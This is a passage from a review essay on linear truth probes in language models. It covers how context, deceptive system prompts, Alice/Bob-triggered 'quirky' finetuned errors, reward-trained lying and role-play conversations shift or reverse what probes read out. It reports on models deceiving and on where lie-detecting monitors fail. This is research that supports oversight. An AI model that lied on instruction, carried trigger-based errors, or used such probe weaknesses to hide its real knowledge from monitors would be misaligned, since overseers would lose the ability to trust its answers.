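| Llama2-7b, mass-mean, trained without premises | 19 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
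| Llama2-7b, logistic, trained with premises | 18 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Llama2-7b, mass-mean, trained with premises | 14 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Llama2-13b, logistic, trained without premises | 17 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama2-13b, mass-mean, trained without premises | 20 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Llama2-13b, logistic, trained with premises | 17 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
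| Llama2-13b, mass-mean, trained with premises | 17 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

These shares are ratios of averages, whereas Schouten and colleagues computed error scores for each item and then took a trimmed mean, which leaves out the extremes. For the layer-16 probe, a ratio of 0.32 would imply an E3 of 0.32 and an E4 of 0.68, but the published scores are 0.21 and 1.36. An item's E4 can exceed 1 only if the label pushes the hypothesis past its starting point or more than doubles the premise effect. The low E3 makes the second unlikely as a general explanation, so on many items the label must have made the premise count against the hypothesis.

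The baseline probably accounts for part of the gap. The paper gives a single average for all hypotheses on their own, combining supported and contradicted ones. In EntailmentBank the supported hypotheses are the right answers to school questions, and the model can answer some of these without a premise, so they should score somewhat above 0.50 on their own. If they scored 0.59 and the contradicted ones 0.41, the overall average would still be 0.50, but the label would have cancelled the whole premise effect. The item-by-item scores avoid this problem by comparing each hypothesis with its own score without a premise.

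"About a third" is therefore best treated as a high estimate for that probe. For most items, the verdict on the hypothesis follows the label more closely than it follows the model's knowledge of the premise. The scores don't show how the model represents the labelled premise itself. The model could encode the premise as true without using it to judge the answer.

### Descriptions of an unseen picture

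If stored knowledge is why the model still treats a denied premise as true, the effect should disappear when the model has no relevant knowledge. The second dataset, SNLI, can test this. Each premise describes a picture, for example by saying that four children are playing in water, and each hypothesis makes a further claim about it, such as that the children are wet. The model isn't given the picture, so it should have no basis for treating a description as correct when the prompt marks it "incorrect".

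The result was the opposite of what this reasoning predicts. At layer 13 of Llama2-7b, the logistic probe trained without premises gave supported hypotheses an average of 0.67 after descriptions marked "correct" and 0.75 after the same descriptions marked "incorrect", against an overall average of 0.50 with no description. An earlier version of the paper, which used a simpler prompt, had the same reversal at layer 15, with averages of 0.67 and 0.71. The reversal doesn't hold at every layer, however. At layer 20 in the published version, the averages are in the expected order, with 0.65 for "correct" and 0.57 for "incorrect".

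A known flaw in SNLI could produce the reversal. The wording of a hypothesis often reveals whether its premise supports it, so a probe trained on hypotheses alone can learn verbal patterns instead of truth. Schouten and colleagues think this affected their logistic probe. Probes trained with premises give a cleaner comparison because they can learn to use the premise. These probes' item-by-item scores differ sharply between the datasets.

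| Probe trained with premises | EntailmentBank: E3 | EntailmentBank: E4 | SNLI: E3 | SNLI: E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b, logistic | 0.08 | 1.16 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Llama2-7b, mass-mean | 0.04 | 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Llama2-13b, logistic | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama2-13b, mass-mean | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Labelling the premises incorrect cancels or slightly reverses their effect on EntailmentBank, where the model has probably learned that they are true. About half of the effect remains on SNLI, where the model cannot have learned whether the premises are true. Stored knowledge would produce the opposite pattern, so it is a poor explanation for the remaining effect.

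Word association could explain both results, since "water" makes "wet" more likely whatever label follows, and "winter" does the same for "December". Association alone doesn't explain why the datasets differ, because EntailmentBank premises also share words and topics with the right answers, and the label mostly works there. The difference may come from what each denial means. Denying that December falls in winter removes the reason for choosing December, whereas denying that a picture shows four children playing in water still suggests that there are children in the picture, and perhaps only the number is wrong. A careful human reader might also think the children are more likely to be wet after reading this denial.

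### Premises that should not matter

Two more error scores measure how far irrelevant text moves the hypothesis. Schouten and colleagues replaced every letter of the premise with a random one for E1, and used a premise unrelated to the hypothesis for E2. Each score is the size of the change divided by the size of the premise effect, so a score of 1 means that irrelevant text moves the hypothesis as far as a relevant premise does.

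The layer-16 probe scored 1.04 on random letters and 0.90 on unrelated premises. In Llama2-13b, the comparable probe scored 1.80 and 1.45, so the larger model was, if anything, more sensitive to irrelevant context. Training with premises lowered the scores for the smaller model's logistic probe to 0.52 and 0.58, still more than half of a real premise's effect. When irrelevant text shifts a probe this much, its reading for a single labelled claim is hardly informative. Averages over many items are safer because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel.

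These scores also help test whether word association is the main cause of the movement. The unrelated premises in EntailmentBank are still on topic. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, one of them is about clouds and dust blocking light. Compared with random letters, these premises moved the hypothesis slightly less with the layer-16 probe and only slightly further with the probe trained with premises. If shared vocabulary were the main cause, they should have moved it much further. But E1 and E2 measure only the size of the movement, so topical words could still push the hypothesis consistently towards "true" while random letters push it either way. A direct test would use premises that share words with the hypothesis but are irrelevant to it, mark them "correct" and "incorrect", and record the direction of the change.

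Schouten and colleagues found no layer in Llama2-7b where a probe classified the hypothesis correctly regardless of the context. Such a layer would be useful for recovering stored knowledge. Wherever a probe beat chance, its output also depended on the premises, even if it was trained without them. Training probes with and without premises also produced different directions, which suggests that the model represents a claim's truth within a context somewhat separately from its truth on its own.

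The layer-16 probe gave the right verdict on 93% of EntailmentBank hypotheses with affirmed premises, compared with 80% for Llama2-7b's own output, which Schouten and colleagues measured by comparing the probabilities the model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" as the next word. They nevertheless conclude that the probe's readings are too incoherent to count as beliefs. In a separate experiment, they found that altering a premise's activations changed the reading for the hypothesis, which is evidence that the model uses the direction when it draws the inference.

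In the later layers of OLMo-7b, instruction tuning made the output of probes trained without premises depend more on whether the premises were marked "correct" or "incorrect". They made more E4 errors relative to E3 errors in the tuned version than in the untuned one. Schouten and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. The comparison covers a single 7-billion-parameter model. If the result holds more widely, stored knowledge will be harder to recover from the later layers of instruction-tuned models, which include nearly every chatbot, than from those of untuned ones.

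### How far context turns the truth direction

Context can also change a probe's output by rotating the truth direction. Adarsh and colleagues found this in the four instruction-tuned models they tested, which had 3 to 12 billion parameters. They prompted the models to support or refute a statement and used the known facts to label which answer was true and which was false. They took the activations at the prompt's last token, just before the model answered.

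With v_c for the truth vector (the true activation minus the false one) in context and v_n for the one without, their two measures are the angle between the vectors and the ratio of their squared lengths:

θ = arccos[(v_c · v_n) / (|v_c| |v_n|)]

m = |v_c|² / |v_n|²

An m above 1 means that the passage has moved the true and false answers further apart. A probe that still points along the old direction detects √m · cos θ times the separation it did before. At 60 degrees with no change in length, half of the separation remains. At 45 degrees with m = 2, all of it remains, because the greater length makes up for the turn. The true and false answers swap sides only when the angle exceeds 90 degrees.

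The angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers. This probably means little, since probes also do badly there and two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular. In the Llama and Mistral models, the angle then fell sharply from about layer 9 to a minimum near layer 15. The fall came later in the two smaller models. After the fall, the angle stayed level for most datasets.

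One of the exceptions was a dataset of passages written to contradict what language models have learned. For these passages, the angle rose again in the later layers in three of the four models, and it was consistently larger than for passages that agreed with stored knowledge. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that agreeing passages and stored knowledge reinforce the same direction, while conflicting passages continue to compete with stored knowledge through the later layers.

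The contradicting passages were also longer, at 82 words on average compared with 51, and longer text might turn the vector further regardless of content. Controls make this unlikely. Adarsh and colleagues replaced each passage with several kinds of irrelevant text, most of them matched for length. At the final layer of the Llama model, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did. Agreeing passages turned it about 2 degrees further than random letters or random words did, and 7 to 10 degrees less than irrelevant text made of grammatical sentences. The difference between contradicting passages and irrelevant text was nearly as large in the Mistral model, but only 2 to 5 degrees in the smallest model.

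Contradiction had no such consistent effect on length. At the final layer of the Llama model, m was 1.20 for contradicting passages and 1.34 for agreeing ones, and in the Mistral and Qwen models it was close to 1 for both. Only the smallest model had a higher m for contradicting passages, 1.26 against 1.16. So a passage that disputes a fact does not generally bring the true and false answers closer together, and the difference between them remains, but in a somewhat different direction. Jayabahu sees this kind of rotation and rescaling as the geometric reason why a probe trained in the wrong kind of context can fail even though the information is still present.

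However, the angle does not show whether the model favours the passage or the known facts. The known facts determine which answer counts as true, so the truth vector exists even if the passage has led the model to represent the opposite as true. Each prompt also told the model which answer to give, so the vector may reflect both whether an answer is true and whether the model is about to give it. The angles did not reliably predict how the passage would change the model's probabilities for "True" and "False". Adarsh and colleagues add that their models may never have learned some of the facts that the passages contradict, because the dataset's creators intended it for larger models.

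### Questions that take no side

A prompt can also change the truth direction without asserting anything. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". They trained separate probes on the two kinds of prompt at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For simple facts, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Probes trained on differently worded questions, however, aligned closely with one another.

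Poulis and colleagues then looked for the part of the prompt that caused the change. Replacing the final "Answer:" with "Answer." made almost no difference. Removing the word "Answer" but keeping the question brought the direction back close to that of the bare statements. Two control prompts kept "Answer:" but replaced the question, one with a nonsense phrase and the other with an instruction to read the sentence. These also turned the direction, though less than the question did. The change therefore seems to need both a question about correctness and a point where the model is due to answer. This suggests that the probe measures something closer to the verdict the model is about to give than to its passive representation of the sentence.

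Probes trained on bare statements were less accurate on the question prompts, and for simple facts their accuracy fell sharply at particular layers. But the question also made truth directions more similar across subjects. At layer 25, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts when the statements stood alone, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 when a question was added. The control prompts brought no such improvement. In the Gemma models the question helped transfer between different pairs of tasks, so which pairs benefit depends on the model family.

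The probes did worse on claims that took several steps to check, whichever prompt was used. A probe trained on statements about which of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, and a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The drop began at three cities. With two, the model can check that both match, but with three it has to count. The truth direction accounted for 17% of the variation in activations for plain city statements and about 1% for the five-city lists. The hypotheses used by Schouten and colleagues also require a step of inference from the premises, so some of their incoherent readings may come from a faint truth direction rather than confusion over the labels.

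Labelling a premise incorrect could lower a probe's score merely because the extra words change the direction along which the model represents truth, as the question "Is the following correct?" does. An experimenter can check for this by adding a prompt of the same length and form that doesn't label the premise correct or incorrect, and by training the probe on prompts that already include a request for a verdict.

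## Instructions and trained cues to answer falsely

A prompt can also tell the model to answer falsely without labeling any fact as false. If the model complies, it asserts a claim that its stored knowledge contradicts, and a readout that still followed the truth would classify that claim as false (asserted true but encoded false). In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge factual statements as "True" or "False" under three system prompts. The truthful prompt described an honest assistant that must assess the statement correctly, the deceptive prompt described a dishonest one that must assess it incorrectly, and the neutral prompt did not mention honesty.

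The table gives the percentage of simple statements that each model judged correctly.

| Model | Affirmative, neutral prompt | Affirmative, deceptive prompt | Negated, deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.33 | 10.25 | 32.37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.13 | 15.87 | 44.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.06 | 49.38 | 57.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.02 | 59.84 | 69.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.21 | 60.17 | 68.68 |
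| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.60 | 78.55 | 85.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.03 | 92.16 | 61.47 |

At most two of the models readily follow the deceptive instruction, although Long and colleagues write that all of them do. Mistral-7B barely complied on affirmative statements. A score near 50% is hard to interpret, because a model that answered "False" to everything would get about half of a balanced set right without reversing any answers. Gemma-2-2B scored between 48.8% and 50.1% on six of the seven kinds of statement, which looks more like a constant answer than selective lying.

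### What a probe trained under one prompt can show

Long and colleagues analyzed the internal activations of the two models that complied most, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained separate linear probes for each prompt at every layer, using the residual stream at the last token before the answer. The probes were trained to predict the instructed answer, which is the truth under the truthful and neutral prompts and its reverse under the deceptive one. The probes succeeded under all three prompts, and their accuracy on simple statements peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the model's factual signal is preserved, and that later layers merely make the opposite word more probable.

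A probe's success at predicting the instructed answer doesn't establish whether the model represents the truth, only the false answer it is about to give, or both. If a probe with weights w predicts the truth under the deceptive prompt, a probe with weights −w predicts the reversed answer exactly as well, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z).

The paper argues that "a single mid-layer hyper-plane" predicts the instructed label under all three prompts, but the probes had a separate boundary for each prompt. A single boundary that predicted this label under every prompt would count against the paper's conclusion. The instructed label reverses with the prompt while the truth does not, so the boundary would be tracking the answer rather than the truth.

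Someone who knows that the model has been given the deceptive prompt doesn't need a probe to recover the truth. They could reverse the probe's verdict, but Llama answered about 90% of the affirmative statements wrongly, so reversing its output would work too. Eliciting latent knowledge requires a readout that gives the right verdict whether or not the model is lying.

The way to tell whether a probe tracks truth or the model's coming answer is to train it under the truthful prompt and apply it, unchanged, under the deceptive one. A probe that tracks truth would keep an AUROC (a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance) near 1, while one that tracks the answer would fall to near 0. Long and colleagues report no such test. They did apply their probes to new kinds of statement, including conjunctions and open-domain claims, but only under the prompt each probe was trained on. On these statements,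 the better of their two methods peaked at 84% in Llama under the truthful prompt and 80% under the deceptive one.

### Where the representations shifted

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to compare the prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. For each prompt, they averaged the features over a whole dataset, then measured how far apart the averages were. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages separated most sharply between layers 10 and 16 of 32. In Gemma, they differed most at layer 21 of 42. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close together throughout.

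This locates an effect of the deceptive prompt, but the effect may not be on how the model represents truth. In a balanced dataset, the contributions of true and false statements to the average roughly cancel, leaving mostly the difference between the prompts themselves, one of which contains the word "honest" and the other "dishonest". At layer 16, one of the two features that changed most was active almost only under the truthful prompt. That feature could represent an instruction to be accurate while the model's representation of Tokyo's location stayed the same.

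The prompts already produce different activations in the layers where the probes work best, so the instruction has affected the model's representation by that point. This also fits poorly with the idea that the instruction only changes word choice in late layers.

### Carrying a probe from honest to lying prompts

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, had already run the missing test on an older model, LLaMA-2-70b-chat. They kept only easy statements, which a smaller model judged correctly with high confidence, so that a false answer was unlikely to come from ignorance. When prompted to lie, the model tended to answer "False" whatever the statement, until they began its reply with words such as "The statement is definitely". With the best prompts, its accuracy was above 95% when it was told to be honest and below 5% when it was told to lie.

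Campbell and colleagues trained a truth probe on the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention mechanism) at the last token. Up to about layer 23 of 80, many of the probes trained under the honest prompt also worked under the lying prompt, with accuracies reaching about 90%. After that layer, many had accuracies as low as 10% under the lying prompt, and the weights of probes trained under the two prompts pointed in nearly opposite directions. They suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the estimate around layers 19 to 23.

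Copying the attention outputs of layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into a lying run raised the model's accuracy from 2% to 63%, which supports this location. However, the transfer results come from one topic and one pair of prompts, and the model has thousands of heads, so some would transfer well by luck. The change with depth is stronger evidence, since the same kind of probe that ranks statements by truth in early layers ranks many of them backwards in later layers.

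Two probes trained under different prompts can differ even when the model's representation has hardly changed, which is another reason to use a single probe across prompts. Jayabahu used 14 differently worded instructions to tell Llama-3.1-8B to lie to a rival about a secret value. Probes trained separately on the truthful cases for each wording scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on the lies. A single probe, trained with a fifteenth wording and not retrained, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. The separate probes alone would have made it seem that some instructions reversed the model's representation of truth and others left it intact.

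What a probe detects also depends on how its training examples are labeled. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on deception that nobody had requested classified instructed deception with 82% to 98% accuracy, depending on the layer. These probes sort responses into deceptive and honest ones, which they could do by detecting that the model is deceiving, without any information about which claim is true.

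### Models that err when "Bob" is in the prompt

Mallen and colleagues designed their experiment around the transfer test. They finetuned eight base models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error, meant to be plausible, when it contains the name Bob. For example, when the name is Bob, a model asked whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere answers as if the question were about the Eastern hemisphere, so it answers yes for Sydney and no for New York. On addition problems with Bob in the prompt, the model accepts a sum if it equals the correct result with the first digit increased by one, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

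Bob is therefore right about Tokyo, which is both north and east, so his answers are not always the reverse of the truth. His false answers are less closely tied to the truth than those in Long and colleagues' experiment, where anyone who knows either the true or the false answer can compute the other.

The probes learn from Alice's prompts only, where the correct answer and the model's answer coincide, as in Jayabahu's ally cases. In Bob's prompts they come apart wherever Bob is wrong. Mallen and colleagues measured the outcome as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

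PGR = (AUROC − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. Both probes use the final layer, and all scores are measured against the correct answers. The average AUROC was 0.53 for the floor and 0.89 for the ceiling. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs (the same question followed by each of the two possible answers), recovered 89% of the gap. Its AUROC was about 0.85 in contexts where the probe had not been trained and the model's own answers were unreliable.

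A harder version trained the probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check easy answers but not hard ones. The same method recovered 75% of the gap on average, with an AUROC of 0.79. The share recovered was 92% for hemispheres and for review sentiment, but 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions.

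Not every dataset tests stored knowledge. Arithmetic tests a skill, while sentiment and inference questions can be answered from the text in the prompt. The datasets on capital cities and on who wrote which book depend on remembered facts, but the models barely learned Bob's errors on them. The floor and ceiling were so close together that the recovered shares on hard questions, −103% for capitals and −276% for books, are meaningless. The hemisphere dataset is the one clear case of remembered facts in the results, and the probe did well there both on all questions (91%) and on the hard ones.

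Mallen and colleagues considered three ways a model might represent the two characters' knowledge. It might represent each character's answers only when that character is present, in which case no probe could recover the truth from Bob's prompts. It might represent both at all times. Or it might keep one central representation, usually of the truth, and adjust the output to suit the character. Probes trained on Alice's prompts succeeded on Bob's, which counts against the first possibility. But probes trained to predict Bob's errors did not switch to Alice's correct answers when applied to her prompts. So it seems that a false answer can also have a representation that persists across contexts, in which case persistence alone does not show that a feature represents truth.

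Contrast-consistent search, which trains without labels, recovered 66% of the gap when trained on Alice's prompts. Its results on Alice's data predicted its results on Bob's unusually well, so a user would have known which probes to trust. But it recovered only 15% on Bob's hard questions when trained on all the data, including Bob's prompts, even though the ability to use such unlabelled data was meant to be its main advantage.

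### Why the middle layers worked best

Probes trained on Alice's prompts generalised well in the middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes tracked the model's output instead of the truth. A likely reason is that the later layers prepare the next word. A late-layer probe trained on Alice's prompts can use both the truth and the upcoming answer. On Bob's prompts, any part of the probe that detects the upcoming answer will track Bob's answer. In a middle layer, the model's answer is not yet determined, so the probe has little besides the truth to learn from.

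The late layers still represent the truth in Bob's contexts. When Mallen and colleagues trained a final-layer probe with correct labels in those contexts, it scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for the equivalent probe in Alice's. The probe trained in Alice's contexts fails to transfer to Bob's because it has learned a direction that means something different there.

A user of such a probe has to choose the layer without seeing Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which the probe's advantage over chance, measured on the kind of data it was trained on, reached 95% of its maximum. If chance is 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, the rule selects the first layer that scores at least 0.88. This avoids the late layers and doesn't require knowing when the model is lying.

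### Tests of 2025 and 2026

Jayabahu found the same change with depth in a model that had learned through rewards to deceive. In one training run of Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on truthful cases ranked the lies perfectly by truth at earlier layers, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27.

In a variant of the game, the prompt does not state the secret value, so the model has to work it out, for instance from a rule about which of two queues is longer. Probes trained on truthful and deceptive cases together scored at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is evidence that they were not just reading a copy of something in the prompt. But in the run for which Jayabahu gives the rate, Gemma lied in only about half of the cases where it was supposed to, and repeated attempts to train a model to lie reliably about an inferred value failed. The case that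 matters most for lie detection, a model that reliably lies about something it had to work out, remains untested in this setting.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested the original paper's anomaly detector on quirky versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but did not repeat the experiments on transferring truth probes. The detector learns what activations look like in Alice's contexts and flags anything unusual. In the original paper, it separated Bob's examples from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston and colleagues suspected that it was partly detecting the names, so they replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names for each role. In Mistral, detection got worse or failed to improve on every dataset except one. In Llama, the average scores outside arithmetic were all below 0.8 and often close to chance.

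This problem does not affect the 89% figure. An anomaly detector has to tell Alice's examples from Bob's, and it can do so by detecting the name. The truth probe has to rank Bob's examples among themselves, and detecting the name cannot improve that ranking because all of them contain it. The new experiments raise a different concern, because some models never learned to behave differently for the two roles on some datasets. A transfer test in those cases would provide no evidence about lying.

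### A name compared with an argument

The name Bob cues the model to change its answer, but it isn't evidence about where Sydney is, so it gives the model no reason to change its estimate of the truth. In contrast, the model might treat a document that argues for a false claim, or a user who insists on one, as evidence, and its estimate could change. A probe that still tracked the estimate would then give the wrong answer. Success with quirky models therefore probably overstates how well a probe would do in a persuasive context.

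Other features of the design make the truth easier to find. Half of the finetuning rewards correct answers, so each model has to keep computing them. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained one copy of a model on correct answers and removed that incentive from a second copy by training it only on incorrect ones. Zolfaghari does not claim that the second copy still represents the correct answers, and the experiment doesn't test this. Probes could tell the two copies apart almost perfectly, but from the first layer onwards they could also detect finetuning regardless of its content. Quirky models avoid this confound because the same weights answer for both Alice and Bob.

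The wording of some prompts also helps explain the results. In the hemisphere dataset, the question is whether Bob thinks the city is in the Northern hemisphere. If he does, "yes" is correct even when he is wrong, and a model could give that answer while separately representing the city's real location. The arithmetic prompts only put Bob's name before the answer, so this explanation does not cover all the results.

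Mallen and colleagues also changed the weights as little as possible, by training a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. When they finetuned all the parameters, the share that the best method recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 76% to 69% (excluding the largest model). More extensive training to answer falsely might lower it further. A direct comparison between a trigger and an argument would keep the model, the questions and Alice's probe fixed, and replace Bob's name with a passage that argues for his answer.

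## Conversations, role-play and fiction

A conversation can imply a different set of facts without labelling any claim false. If a chatbot has spent several turns describing the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions), its next answer about them will most likely fit what it has already written. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model's truth readout changes with its answers, mainly using the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

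They used two sets of yes/no questions. The general questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. The topic questions concerned whatever the conversation was about. "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by preferring one word. Lampinen and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on the general questions, reading at the answer word, and summarised its output with a margin score:

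margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. Suppose the question is "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences) and the factual answer is "No". If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −3 for "No" and −1 for "Yes", the question adds −2. The probe now ranks the false answer above the factual one, although it classifies both as false. A negative margin therefore shows that the order has reversed, but it doesn't show that the model encodes the false answer as true.

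### Opposite day

The first test used a short prompt in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, and in one the model says that the Earth is larger than the sun. A probe trained without this prompt cleanly separated true from false answers to new science questions when no other text came before them. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way, as did both kinds of probe in another model, Qwen3 14B.

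Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model treats as the right one to give. That answer is usually true, because developers train chatbots to answer truthfully. Jayabahu's ally cases have the same ambiguity, and Lampinen and colleagues used the same remedy. They added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, labelled by the real facts, so that the probe had to find a direction that works whether or not the model is inverting its answers. All the results below come from probes trained this way unless stated otherwise.

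This rules out a probe that only tracks the expected reply. But a probe could pass the opposite-day test by tracking what the speaker in the text appears to believe, because a person playing opposite day still knows the real answers. Such a probe would go wrong in a conversation where the speaker believes something false, such as one where a person sincerely preaches about chakras.

### Two conversations that reversed the readout

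Lampinen and colleagues used two main conversations. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. They included the second because the answers to its factual questions are less open to dispute. Gemma hadn't produced either conversation, but they replayed each script as though it had and asked their questions at successive points.

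The margin for the general questions stayed roughly constant in both conversations, while the margin for the topic questions became negative. Gemma's answers changed similarly. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
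| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

On opposite day, the answers are mostly wrong, but the retrained probe can still recover the facts. After the chakras conversation, the answers to the topic questions are all wrong, and the probe is wrong too. This difference would not be visible from the answers alone.

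The general questions stayed stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer where the probe did best on held-out general questions, including in the conversations being tested. The reversal doesn't depend on that choice. It appeared in the first layers where the probe could classify general facts reliably, about a third of the way through the model, and persisted in later layers. In the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, by contrast, a probe could avoid the false answer by reading from a middle layer. Training the probe without the opposite-day data also made little difference to the result.

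The consciousness conversation also moved the scores of all answers to the topic questions somewhat towards "false", including those of the false answers. The reversal was still clear when Lampinen and colleagues plotted factual and false answers separately.

The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and small in the 4-billion-parameter one. Lampinen and colleagues could not tell whether size matters in itself or whether the smallest model makes poor use of a long context. They also could not run the conversations on Qwen3 14B, because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, which left no reliable baseline for measuring a change.

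Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without truth labels, did worse than the supervised probe. Out of 100 runs on Gemma, Lampinen and colleagues kept the 70 whose probes classified at least 90% of the general questions correctly without a conversation. Without a conversation, most of these probes also beat chance on the topic questions. After a conversation, they were often at or below chance on the topic questions, and many fell below chance even on general science. The supervised probe remained accurate on facts that the conversation didn't cover.

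### Evidence that the readout follows a role

Lampinen and colleagues explain these changes as role-play. On this view, the model continues the text as the character the conversation suggests, and its activations represent what is true for that character. The alternative explanation is that the conversation has led the model to treat the claim as better supported.

Lampinen and colleagues found that a live conversation with Gemma about consciousness, with the user's side kept as close as possible to the published one, had much the same effect as the replayed script. The model therefore need not have produced the claims itself, as long as the text attributes them to it. The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user reveals that this was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. That single exchange moved the margin for the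 chakras questions a long way towards the factual side, although the margin did not become positive. The margin for general questions unexpectedly fell, but Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

The strongest evidence comes from a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. The readout swung back and forth as the model took each side in turn. This is hard to explain as persuasion, because every earlier argument remains in the context. A model that was weighing them all should drift towards one side or settle in between, rather than reverse whenever the speaker changes.

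In the fiction comparison, the user asked for a story, the model supplied one, and the user then asked the questions. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly moved the readout. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and that has the same name as the model reading it, moved the readout somewhat more, but far less than the conversations did. This story shares its subject with the consciousness conversation, so the subject alone can't account for the reversal. But the two also differ in wording and in how directly they address the questions. A cleaner test would use the same sentences twice, first as a fictional character's lines and then as the model's own replies.

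Role-play and persuasion may be hard to separate. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for beliefs that last only as long as a context, and a model that represents a claim as true while playing a part would resemble a model with such a belief. In either case, the probe's readout on the claim's topic gives the answer the conversation supports. In the chakras conversation, steering along a related direction even affected Gemma's answers in the opposite way from steering without any context.

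### When a probe follows the answer the model keeps

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied more ordinary conversations, in which a user responds to a short factual answer by asking again, agreeing or objecting. Tran averaged last-layer activations over the words of the model's first answer, trained a probe to predict from them whether that answer was correct, and then applied the probe unchanged to later answers.

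If this probe tracked truth, its score should not rise when a wrong answer stays wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose for 79 of the 80 distinct questions that the model got wrong and then got wrong again on request. The score also rose when the model switched to the correct answer and fell when it abandoned a correct one. Tran concludes that the probe tracks which answer the model keeps, rather than whether that answer is true. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support after Tran cleaned up the model's answers, but the pattern did not hold on new questions in the other four models. The probe reads the last layer, where Mallen and colleagues would expect it to pick up the model's output, so the result might not extend to middle layers.

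The content of the user's message changed the answers themselves. Asking again or agreeing with the model almost never corrected an error, but supplying the correct answer often did, whether or not the user also said the model was wrong. Supplying a plausible false answer led the model away from correct answers in the same way. Tran also cites an experiment by Sarkar and colleagues in which two language models held a dialogue and one model's assertion shifted the other's linear representation of whether a claim was true.

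### Playing Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports a very different result. The researchers had models play people from the past, because we know both what those characters should believe and what is now known to be true. The 15 main personas were ten historical figures, including Ada Lovelace and Marie Curie, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, the researchers collected several kinds of statement, with 120 of each kind. Charles Darwin in about 1882, the example in their online summary, illustrates the four most important kinds.

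| | Darwin would endorse it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

Nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. The main comparison is between the two false claims. A truth probe should treat them alike because both are false and their topics are similar, so any difference that appears when the model plays Darwin must come from the role.

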